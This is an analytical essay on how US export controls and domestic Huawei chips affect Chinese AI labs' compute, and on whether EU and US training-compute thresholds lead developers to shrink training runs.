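Chinese labs could ease the conflict between serving and training by serving users with domestic chips and keeping their Nvidia chips for training. They seem to do this to some extent. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) examined vacancies at six companies. One ByteDance posting favored applicants with experience of Huawei's Ascend or other Chinese chips, while another, for the software that runs its language models, required knowledge of Nvidia's CUDA programming tools. Z.ai told applicants that it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on domestic chips, but that model has only 16 billion parameters, probably 10 to 100 times fewer than the labs' largest models.

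Wu and colleagues guess that Chinese labs use domestic chips quite often for inference but rarely to pre-train large models. Job postings can show which skills a company wants, but not how many chips of each kind it has or how it uses them.

Training is harder than running a model partly because it takes about three times as many operations per token. A large training run also needs thousands of chips to exchange results at every step, so one slow or broken chip can hold up the rest. A much smaller group can answer a user's request on its own. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a group of 64 has a failure about every four weeks, but a cluster of 10,000 has one every four or five hours.

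Software is another obstacle. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe what they heard at an AI conference in Shanghai in July. Engineers rated Huawei's chips about two generations behind the leading international ones, and adapting models to them took engineering time. Triolo expected Moonshot to keep pre-training its main models on Nvidia chips if it could get enough of them, because Nvidia's software is mature and researchers work faster with it. A lab that switches to domestic chips may therefore lose researchers' time as well as computing power.

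Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, with full-scale shipments in the second half of the year, according to The Standard (2026). ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba sought to order the chips after DeepSeek released V4. Output was likely to fall short of demand because US controls also stop China from buying the most advanced chip-making equipment. By August, Huawei had sold out of the older Ascend 910C, according to Amanda Liang's *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026).

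The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* (2026) cites a calculation by Chinese media that training a model with 2 trillion parameters would take about 30,000 Ascend 950 chips, or 4% of the planned output of 750,000. The calculation treats the 950 as equal to an H100, which may overstate the 950's performance. Even if the run needed twice as many chips, China would have enough, but the lab would have to compete for them with companies that want chips to serve users.

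Huawei's chips have since been used for more training. In April, Huawei said that its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training, but DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. In June, a team that included Huawei announced that it had post-trained V4-Pro, which DeepSeek had already trained, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, updating all of the model's parameters. The claim came from a social media post by the Shenzhen government, as Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*.

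DeepSeek and Huawei also worked together on software for a system of 128 Ascend 950 chips, according to Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026). DeepSeek published tools for calculation and communication on these chips in September. It had tested its communication software on an experimental setup that engineers adjusted by hand, and Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026) cautions that tests of separate components don't show how well the chips would train a complete model.

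DeepSeek's next major model, V5, would be a better test. According to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026), DeepSeek planned to train it mainly on Ascend 950 chips in 2027. Later in November, people familiar with the matter said that training on Ascend chips had already begun. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has called training on domestic chips a bet that must succeed.

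### Whether export controls caused the shortages

Chinese companies have reasons to complain about compute shortages. Alvin Wang Graylin, who also attended the Shanghai conference, reported that the request he heard most often was for Washington to remove companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. Several people also told him that labs short of compute were more likely to cut corners on safety. The founder of the cybersecurity company 360 asked the Chinese state to build inference clusters and encourage the development of domestic chips, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Tech Execs Propose Policies to Promote AI Use*. These motives are a reason to discount speeches about shortages, but they don't easily explain why Z.ai would limit its sales and refund customers.

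US labs have also been short of compute. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic had raised prices and limited use to cope with demand. That month, Anthropic stopped letting customers use their Claude Code subscriptions with outside agent tools such as OpenClaw. Nvidia, AMD and Google depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for advanced chips, and TSMC's new factories for these chips won't start production until 2027 or 2028. Rationing at a Chinese lab may therefore have the same causes as rationing at a US lab.

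Beijing also caused part of the shortage. In 2025 it blocked imports of Nvidia's H20, then the most powerful chip Nvidia could legally sell in China. It reportedly urged some companies to pause purchases of the faster H200 and use domestic chips instead. Washington and Beijing had both approved H200 exports by April 2026, but they still disagreed about the conditions, and Nvidia had not shipped any.

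Beijing's push for domestic chips is partly a response to the US controls, so forecasters have a reason to include it when estimating the controls' total effect. But they can't assume that Beijing would allow imports of the restricted chips if Washington lifted the controls.

Rental prices could help distinguish the effect of export controls from that of a worldwide chip shortage. If the shortage is worldwide, the same chip should rent for about as much in Shanghai as in Singapore, whereas export controls should make it more expensive in Shanghai. This comparison works only for chips that Beijing allows into China. The AI Futures Project estimates that sanctions make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which is consistent with the controls having an effect, but records of actual rents would be stronger evidence.

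It would also help to know whether labs had money they could not spend on chips, because a lab without money would be short of compute even without controls. Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem. Unfilled orders from labs with the cash to pay for them would support his claim.

A researcher could test whether the controls limited training as well as service by comparing a Chinese lab with a lab elsewhere that had a similar budget and number of users. Both would face growing demand and TSMC's limited capacity, but only the Chinese lab would face the controls. If only the Chinese lab delayed or shrank its training runs, the controls would be the likely cause. The comparison may become easier after the tighter US rules of November 2026. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that these rules led Tencent and Alibaba to warn of delays.

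## Changes in export rules as natural experiments

The United States has changed its controls on AI chips several times since October 2022. Each change is a possible natural experiment, an event that alters conditions for some labs on a known date but not for similar ones. If compute still predicts capability, Chinese models should fall further behind after controls tighten, and the labs that lose the most compute should fall furthest. The results are hard to interpret because labs prepare for new rules and models take months to train.

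### Rule changes from 2022 to 2025

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the October 2022 controls. A year later, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) tightened the limits on chipmaking equipment. A companion rule released the same day tightened the limits on chips and extended them to the H800. BIS said the two rules reinforced the 2022 controls on both buying and making advanced chips.

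The next round dealt mostly with manufacturing. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) applied US controls to more goods made abroad with US technology. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) followed in January and required chip factories to check their customers more carefully. The Trump administration then loosened controls in December 2025 by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*.

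| Date | Change | Main problem for a before-and-after comparison |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US limits on fast chips and chipmaking equipment | Labs could buy the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100 but had slower links |
| October 2023 | US limits extended to the H800 | Labs already had H800s and kept using them |
| December 2024 and January 2025 | Wider US limits on chipmaking | The effect comes through Chinese-made chips and may take years |
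| 2025 | Beijing blocks imports of the H20 | The loss was partly China's choice |
| December 2025 | Washington allows H200 sales | Beijing in effect blocked these imports too |
| November 2026 | US limits on renting chips abroad | US labs tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time |

Stockpiling can even make a ban appear to improve a lab's models. Suppose a lab buys 1,000 chips a month and learns that a ban will start in six months. It doubles its purchases until then, so it has 6,000 more chips than planned when the ban starts. Its stock doesn't fall below the planned level until six months later. If a model then takes six months to train and test, the first model trained with fewer chips than planned comes out a year after the ban starts. Anyone who compared the lab's models from just before and just after the ban would probably see an improvement.

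The rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024 came 12 to 14 months apart, so the effects of each may have started to appear around when the next one arrived. For example, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s and released it 14 months after the United States banned exports of that chip to China.

The chipmaking rules work even more slowly. They may explain some of the trouble Chinese manufacturers had in 2026, when SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's processors, still couldn't produce the most advanced chips. The memory maker CXMT had begun producing HBM3, a type of fast memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output was usable. The Hindustan Times attributes much of the industry's difficulty to a lack of high-end tools. A rule from 2024 may therefore affect a Chinese lab that trains on Huawei chips in 2027.

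The H200 decision could have tested the effect of loosening export rules. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* calculates that looser rules could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. A congressional committee said that the administration had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. If all of them had been H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s, they would have added between a fifth and a third to published estimates of China's total compute. But many H200s are reportedly sitting in Hong Kong. A researcher who counted approved chips as delivered could wrongly conclude that a large increase in compute had not improved Chinese models.

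The same decision also breaks the condition that firms affected by a natural experiment had no hand in the change. According to the committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Alibaba and ByteDance suggested edits to the proposed conditions of sale, and Nvidia passed their views on to US officials. The Straits Times notes that it isn't clear whether the Commerce Department used them.

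In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips, and in May it said it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the uncertainty that followed. Because the rule never took effect in practice, any change it caused in labs' plans between January and May 2025 would have come mainly from their expectations, which is the mechanism Lucas described. Such a change would be hard to detect in four months, and DeepSeek's sudden fame in January also changed many companies' plans.

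### Firm-level evidence from earlier controls

Economists have had more success with older export controls, because these affected many firms and produced years of data. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 US rule on goods that the Chinese military might use. Officials proposed to control 77 categories of goods but dropped 18 after a review. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported goods in any of the remaining 59 categories before 2007 with firms that had imported only goods in the dropped categories, and followed both groups to 2013. They estimated the rule's effect as the change in the first group minus the change in the second.

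The rule reduced supply. Affected firms' imports of the controlled goods from all countries fell by 55%, so other suppliers did not make up for the loss. The firms' R&D spending rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Domestic suppliers of the controlled goods responded more strongly, more than quadrupling their patent applications related to those goods. This is the best evidence for induced innovation under export controls. But the affected firms' sales fell by 3.4%, which left them somewhat worse off despite the added innovation, much as Acemoglu's model would suggest.

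The comparison has some weaknesses. Officials considered each item's military use and whether China could buy it elsewhere, so the 18 categories they dropped were not a random selection. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm to a similar unaffected one, the increase in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant, though the increase in patents was. Another method gave similar estimates, but several were not statistically significant. That method needed firms with complete records, so its sample was much smaller.

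Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, found the opposite effect for a different kind of control, the Entity List, which is a US register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. They matched listed Chinese firms to unlisted ones in the same industry with similar patent histories, from a sample that included 182 listed firms. After listing, firms filed 9.9% fewer patents, or 14% fewer after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with US inventors. The decline was smaller for firms with many patents of their own.

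Both results can be right, because the 2007 rule took away goods while the Entity List also cut firms off from more knowledgeable people. Other research on the Entity List has found that listed firms increased their R&D and patenting, so this effect is disputed. If the distinction holds, chip controls should have effects like those of the 2007 rule, and losing access to US models should have effects like losing US collaborators. But the analogy with 2007 is imperfect because a chip shortage also limits a lab's experiments.

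Neither study covers the chip controls of 2022 or later, and both count patents, which say little about how capable a model is.

### The rule on foreign data centres

The rule that BIS (2026) announced on 15 November 2026 is the clearest test so far. It took effect four days later and restricts Chinese labs from renting chips in other countries, one of their main substitutes for importing them. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China.

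"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 15,824 units, so the limit is about 758 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take about four months to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run and about a year to repeat V4-Pro's. The limit applies to each data centre, or to several together if they are linked and share work. A lab could in principle rent small clusters in many places for experiments or for serving users, but a large training run needs its chips connected, so the rule should hurt training more than serving users.

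The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. The owner of a data centre needs permission if it begins to rent more than the limit to Chinese companies, even through a middleman, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, with exceptions for US companies. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. In guidance on 1 December, BIS gave the deadline as 17 February 2027 and said it would review requests case by case, according to VOA, the US international broadcaster.

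The rule's main advantage for researchers is that labs cannot stockpile rented computing time before a ban, as they can with chips. Chinese labs also differ in how much they depend on foreign data centres, so researchers can compare them with each other as well as with labs elsewhere. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely on these data centres more than other developers, which train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic chips in China.

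There are still ways round the rule. Moonshot is trying to rent more chips in Europe, and a Chinese consultant told the Hindustan Times that middlemen might lease chips in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. BIS may grant licences, and Beijing may let in the H200s from Hong Kong.

Even the starting date is somewhat unclear. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) notes that BIS says earlier rules already restricted some rental arrangements, but Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. Cautious data centres may have turned Chinese customers away before November. Others may run their customers' training jobs as fast as they can until the 17 February deadline, so some models released in spring 2027 could be the product of that rush.

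### First reported effects

The earliest signs come from a late-November Reuters report, carried by The Business Times, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but had not done so. One person said the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it lost all its foreign computing, because it couldn't find enough in China. It had released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 that July. One person expected K4 around the middle of 2027.

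Moonshot's forecast applies only if the company loses all access, which may not happen. The company also has an interest in persuading Beijing to find it chips and Washington to grant licences. It reportedly gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, which is more convincing evidence than the forecast.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that its shortage of computing could get worse over the next two years, and the company will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head. Executives of listed companies can be penalized for misleading investors, so these on-the-record warnings deserve more weight than anonymous ones. They are still forecasts, however, and a company could blame a chip shortage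 for a model that is late for other reasons.

Z.ai also provided the main evidence on the other side. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let the model match others with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is true, GLM-5.4 matches models 2.7 to 4 times its size.

The claim is weaker evidence about compute than it sounds, because it comes from Z.ai itself and concerns total parameters rather than training compute. GLM-5.4 came out four days after the rule took effect, so Z.ai must have developed it earlier. The model may reflect older shortages or ordinary progress, but not a response to this rule. Z.ai also still wants to build a model four times as large, which suggests that its engineers don't regard clever design as a replacement for scale.

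### Distillation defences as a rival cause

If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, the rule may not be the only cause. One of Reuters' sources blamed part of GLM-5.5's delay on US labs' new defences against distillation. Z.ai planned GLM-5.5 for November, and existing data centres can keep serving Chinese customers until February, so the rule can hardly have caused the original delay unless suppliers withdrew early. The defences or ordinary technical problems are more likely causes. Any further delay into the spring could come from the rule or the defences.

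The two changes should also affect different stages of development. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the defences would have an effect sooner, because they reduce the data available for post-training, which matters most for updates to existing models. He expected the loss of rented chips to do more damage to the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. On his account, a lab hurt mainly by the defences should keep its broad knowledge but improve more slowly at reasoning, coding and agentic tasks, while a lab hurt mainly by the rule should struggle to produce a larger base model.

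Comparing Z.ai with Moonshot gives another clue, because both face the defences but Moonshot depends more on foreign data centres. If Moonshot slows down much more than Z.ai, the rule is probably responsible, whereas equal slowdowns would probably be due to the defences. This evidence would be suggestive at best, because there are only two labs and Moonshot's reported switch to distilling Google's and Meta's models may protect it from the defences.

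### What to expect in 2027

The formula that converts compute ratios into months gives a rough forecast of how losing rented chips would affect the lag. ChinaTalk estimates that these chips supply a third of Chinese labs' compute for advanced models. If the labs lost all of them and replaced none, the ratio of US to Chinese compute would rise 1.5-fold. That would add just under two months to the lag, assuming the leaders' effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Nobody could detect such a change with confidence, because the lag has ranged from 4 to 14 months.

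The effect on the most exposed lab should be much easier to see. By the same formula, Moonshot's lag would grow by about six months if it lost three-quarters of its compute, while the lag of a lab that trains entirely on chips it already owns in China would not change. The difference between Moonshot and DeepSeek is therefore a better measure of the effect than the national gap.

The lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index is a safer measure than release dates alone, because a lab with half as many chips can train the same model in twice the time or a smaller one on schedule. K4 might therefore be released on time but perform worse than expected, or be released late and perform well.

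The earlier accounts based on Lucas, Goodhart and induced innovation lead to different predictions. The dates in the table are inferred from those accounts and from the labs' reported plans.

| Account | By the end of June 2027 | By the end of December 2027 | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute predicts capability as before | Labs finish runs begun before 17 February, and K4 is late or modest | Moonshot's lag grows by several months more than DeepSeek's | Capability index scores by lab |
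| Lucas critique | Labs change their plans before they run out of compute, by moving contracts or adapting software to Huawei's chips | The old relationship misjudges the most exposed labs, in either direction | When labs changed their plans, compared with 17 February |
| Induced innovation | Little effect yet | Moonshot and Alibaba start to need less compute for a given score, relative to DeepSeek and labs outside China | Active parameters and training tokens of each model |
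| Goodhart's law | K4 comes out on time although Moonshot has no known source of chips | Labs' capabilities hold up while they publish less about their hardware | Attempts to repeat published methods, customs data and later prosecutions |
| Distillation defences | Z.ai and Moonshot both fall behind, mainly on reasoning and agentic tests | Both recover if they find other models to learn from | Scores by type of test, and whether the defences hold |

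The third row shows a small early effect because Popp found a gradual response in energy patents. Liu and colleagues found a faster response, with many more firms reporting R&D spending within two years of the 2007 rule. AI labs may respond faster still, but a large jump in efficiency in the spring of 2027 would almost certainly come from work that began before the new rule.

Chan expects Chinese models to fall further behind the leading US models in the near term, although he thinks labs that have already adapted to domestic chips will have a head start. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs.

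Researchers may not have long to make these comparisons. The bank UBS thinks domestic manufacturers could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. If those chips prove good enough for large training runs, the export rules will matter less each year, and a Chinese lab that catches up in 2028 may have done so with more compute rather than better methods.

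## Training-compute thresholds and the models near them

Unlike export controls, a compute threshold lets a lab use as many chips as it likes but imposes legal duties for any model above the threshold. A lab has a reason to stay below it only if avoiding those duties is worth more than the extra compute. Thresholds should therefore affect how labs train models much less than a chip shortage does.

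### The levels in force

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that total or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests. If the Commission agrees, these duties end. The Commission can also impose them on the developer of a model below the threshold if that model is as capable as the most advanced ones.

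The duties began to apply in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU postponed other parts of the Act in 2026 but kept the original timetable for the largest models' duties, according to the National Law Review.

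State laws in California and New York use a higher threshold, 10^26 operations. That number comes from a US executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report on models trained with more than that amount, or with more than 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order when he took office, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recounts.

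The number of models above these levels is growing. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so.

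### Thresholds as a first filter

The AI researcher Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. She adds that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. Some of her evidence comes from small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. But parameter count is a poor guide to training compute, so these comparisons may overstate how much the link has weakened.

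Hooker's example from biology is stronger. A model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded the US order's biology threshold sixfold, yet didn't seem much riskier than earlier models. A developer could also have avoided that threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set. Hooker treats this loophole as a case of Goodhart's law.

Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with one that moves automatically to a set percentile of the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures of risk. This threshold would keep up with the frontier, but a developer couldn't be sure before training whether its model would exceed it, because the percentile would depend on what other developers released.

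Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but think Hooker misunderstands what thresholds are for. In their view, a threshold should only select models for closer scrutiny, and tests of each model should then decide which precautions it needs. They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a full risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that without such a filter, developers would have to run expensive safety tests on every new model, which many start-ups couldn't afford.

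This defence works well against the complaint that thresholds flag harmless models, since those models only undergo some unnecessary testing, but it is weaker when a threshold misses capable models. On Epoch AI's estimates, the EU threshold covers GPT-4, from 2023, but misses Kimi K2.5, from 2026, which scores 22 points higher on the capabilities index. The EU rules would cover Kimi K2.5 only if its training compute were much higher than estimated or the Commission used its power to designate the model.

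Lowering the threshold to keep up with efficiency gains would also bring in older, less capable models. If efficiency triples every year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in mid-2024 would have to fall to about 6 × 10^23 by the end of 2026 to keep selecting the same level of capability. That would cover Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Heim and Koessler say that efficiency gains are a reason to lower a threshold but also a reason to raise it, because they bring more small developers within its scope. They add that the threshold could fall more slowly, or even rise, if society gets better at handling a given capability.

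### Why pre-training compute has become a weaker proxy

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to an article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff. Developers now also use methods that need less compute for the same gain, or that the rules don't count.

| Use of compute | Does the EU count it? | Did the 2023 US order? | Example |
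|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes | Nearly all training compute when the EU drafted its Act |
| Post-training | Yes | Yes | Helped raise OpenAI's score on GPQA Diamond from 48% (GPT-4o) to 77% (o1) |
| Generating synthetic data | Yes, if the data are private | No | Equal to about 25% of Phi-4's pre-training compute |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No | No | DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the compute |
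| Training and running reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning | No | No | OpenAI researchers gave them part of the credit for a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad |
| Running the finished model | No | No | Reasoning for longer or using tools raises scores without more training |

Even when a rule counts post-training compute, it weights every operation equally. Epoch AI estimates that o1's reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that the same amount of extra pre-training would have barely changed the scores. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of reasoning training, because o1 also reasons at length before it answers. It is also uncertain whether OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o.

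Compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Starting from a tenth of pre-training compute, it would have caught up in about four to seven months. That growth couldn't have lasted long, because it would soon have required more chips than any lab had.

Heim and Koessler expected in 2024 that post-training would not let a model skip several generations of growth in compute. R1 is evidence against this, since it was trained with an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold, and scored slightly higher than GPT-4.5 on Epoch AI's index.

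Epoch AI thinks that lowering the thresholds from time to time would probably not be enough, because nobody knows how much each of the newer methods adds or how they affect one another. Lowering them could work if the only change were more efficient pre-training. Epoch AI still considers thresholds useful, since the most capable models will probably keep coming from the developers that spend the most on compute. Transformer suggests also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or for running the model, or covering any model as capable as those above the threshold. The last option would catch more of the right models, but developers would no longer know before training whether the rule applied to them.

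Regulation probably didn't weaken the link between pre-training compute and capability. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, almost a year before the EU's duties applied, and labs had a commercial reason to use any method that improved their models cheaply. We would expect ordinary progress to weaken the link anyway, so the change isn't evidence that labs have responded to thresholds.

### Whether avoiding the duties is worth it

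Labs could still respond to thresholds in the future. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024) that a threshold gives developers one more reason to use less compute, a cost they all want to cut already. He contrasts this with US banking rules that become stricter as a bank grows, since banks generally want to grow anyway.

Ball is right about the direction of the incentive, but its strength depends on how the cost of the duties compares with what the lab would give up to avoid them. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26. The table shows what three hypothetical developers would give up by cutting their runs to 10^25, assuming that complying with the EU rules costs each developer $3 million and that effective compute at the frontier grows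 15-fold a year, as in the earlier estimates of the US–China gap.

| Planned training run | Cost of the run | Compliance cost as a share of the run | Progress lost by cutting to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | $8.4 million | 36% | Less than 1 month |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | $35 million | 9% | 7 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | $700 million | 0.4% | 20 months |

The first developer might well shrink its run. The third would give up almost two years of progress to save less than half a percent of the cost of one run, and its R&D compute probably costs several times more than that run. Large fines don't change this, because a developer can avoid them by complying. A company that already has one model above the threshold also has compliance staff and procedures, so complying should cost less for its next model than for its first. We should therefore expect little response at the frontier, and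 perhaps some from smaller developers whose planned runs are just above the threshold.

That could change as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years. If that continues, a run of 10^25 FLOP that cost $7 million in 2024 will cost less than $2 million in 2028, and many more small developers will be able to afford a model near the threshold. If compliance still costs $3 million, it will then cost more than the run.

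*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that a developer can stay below a training-compute threshold by moving some compute from training to inference and still end up with an equally capable system. The extra inference compute makes each answer more expensive, so this approach suits a model with few users better than a popular chatbot.

### GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro

Ball gives no example of a developer that shrank a training run because of a threshold. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, but Epoch AI doesn't attribute the decrease to regulation. Its explanation is that OpenAI was getting better returns from post-training than it would have from a larger pre-training run.

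The details support Epoch AI. Its estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than six times the EU threshold, so cutting compute to that level would not have freed OpenAI from any EU duties. Moving compute from pre-training to post-training also gained OpenAI nothing under EU rules, since the EU counts both. GPT-5 may have been below the US level of 10^26 FLOP, but no US rule was imposing duties at that level when it came out in August 2025. Trump had revoked the 2023 order, the Commerce Department had said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule (which also used 10^26), and California had not yet passed its law.

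Epoch AI rates its estimate of GPT-5's training compute as speculative. If the errors in such estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is still about an 80% chance that GPT-5 exceeded the EU threshold.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro is much closer to the EU threshold, at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3% below it. This total covers only pre-training, and the EU also counts reinforcement learning and private synthetic data. If these added more than about 3%, which is very likely for a recent reasoning model, V4-Pro is above the threshold. A lab trying to stay below it would probably have left more room, though a regulator looking for avoidance might still find the 3% gap suspicious.

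To test whether developers are avoiding the 10^25 FLOP threshold, one could look for an unusually large number of models just below it and a gap just above it, since a single suspicious model can't show this. Economists use the same method to find taxpayers who keep their income just below the point where a higher rate begins. Outsiders' estimates of training compute are too imprecise for this test, because errors of a factor of three would spread a cluster at 9 × 10^24 across both sides of the threshold.

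Developers' own records would be more precise, but developers notify the Commission only about models above the threshold, and any cluster of models would be below it. The Commission's AI Office can ask developers of smaller general-purpose models for technical documentation, which must include the computing resources used in training. But many open-source models below the threshold are exempt from that requirement, so the AI Office could miss some of the models it would most need to see.
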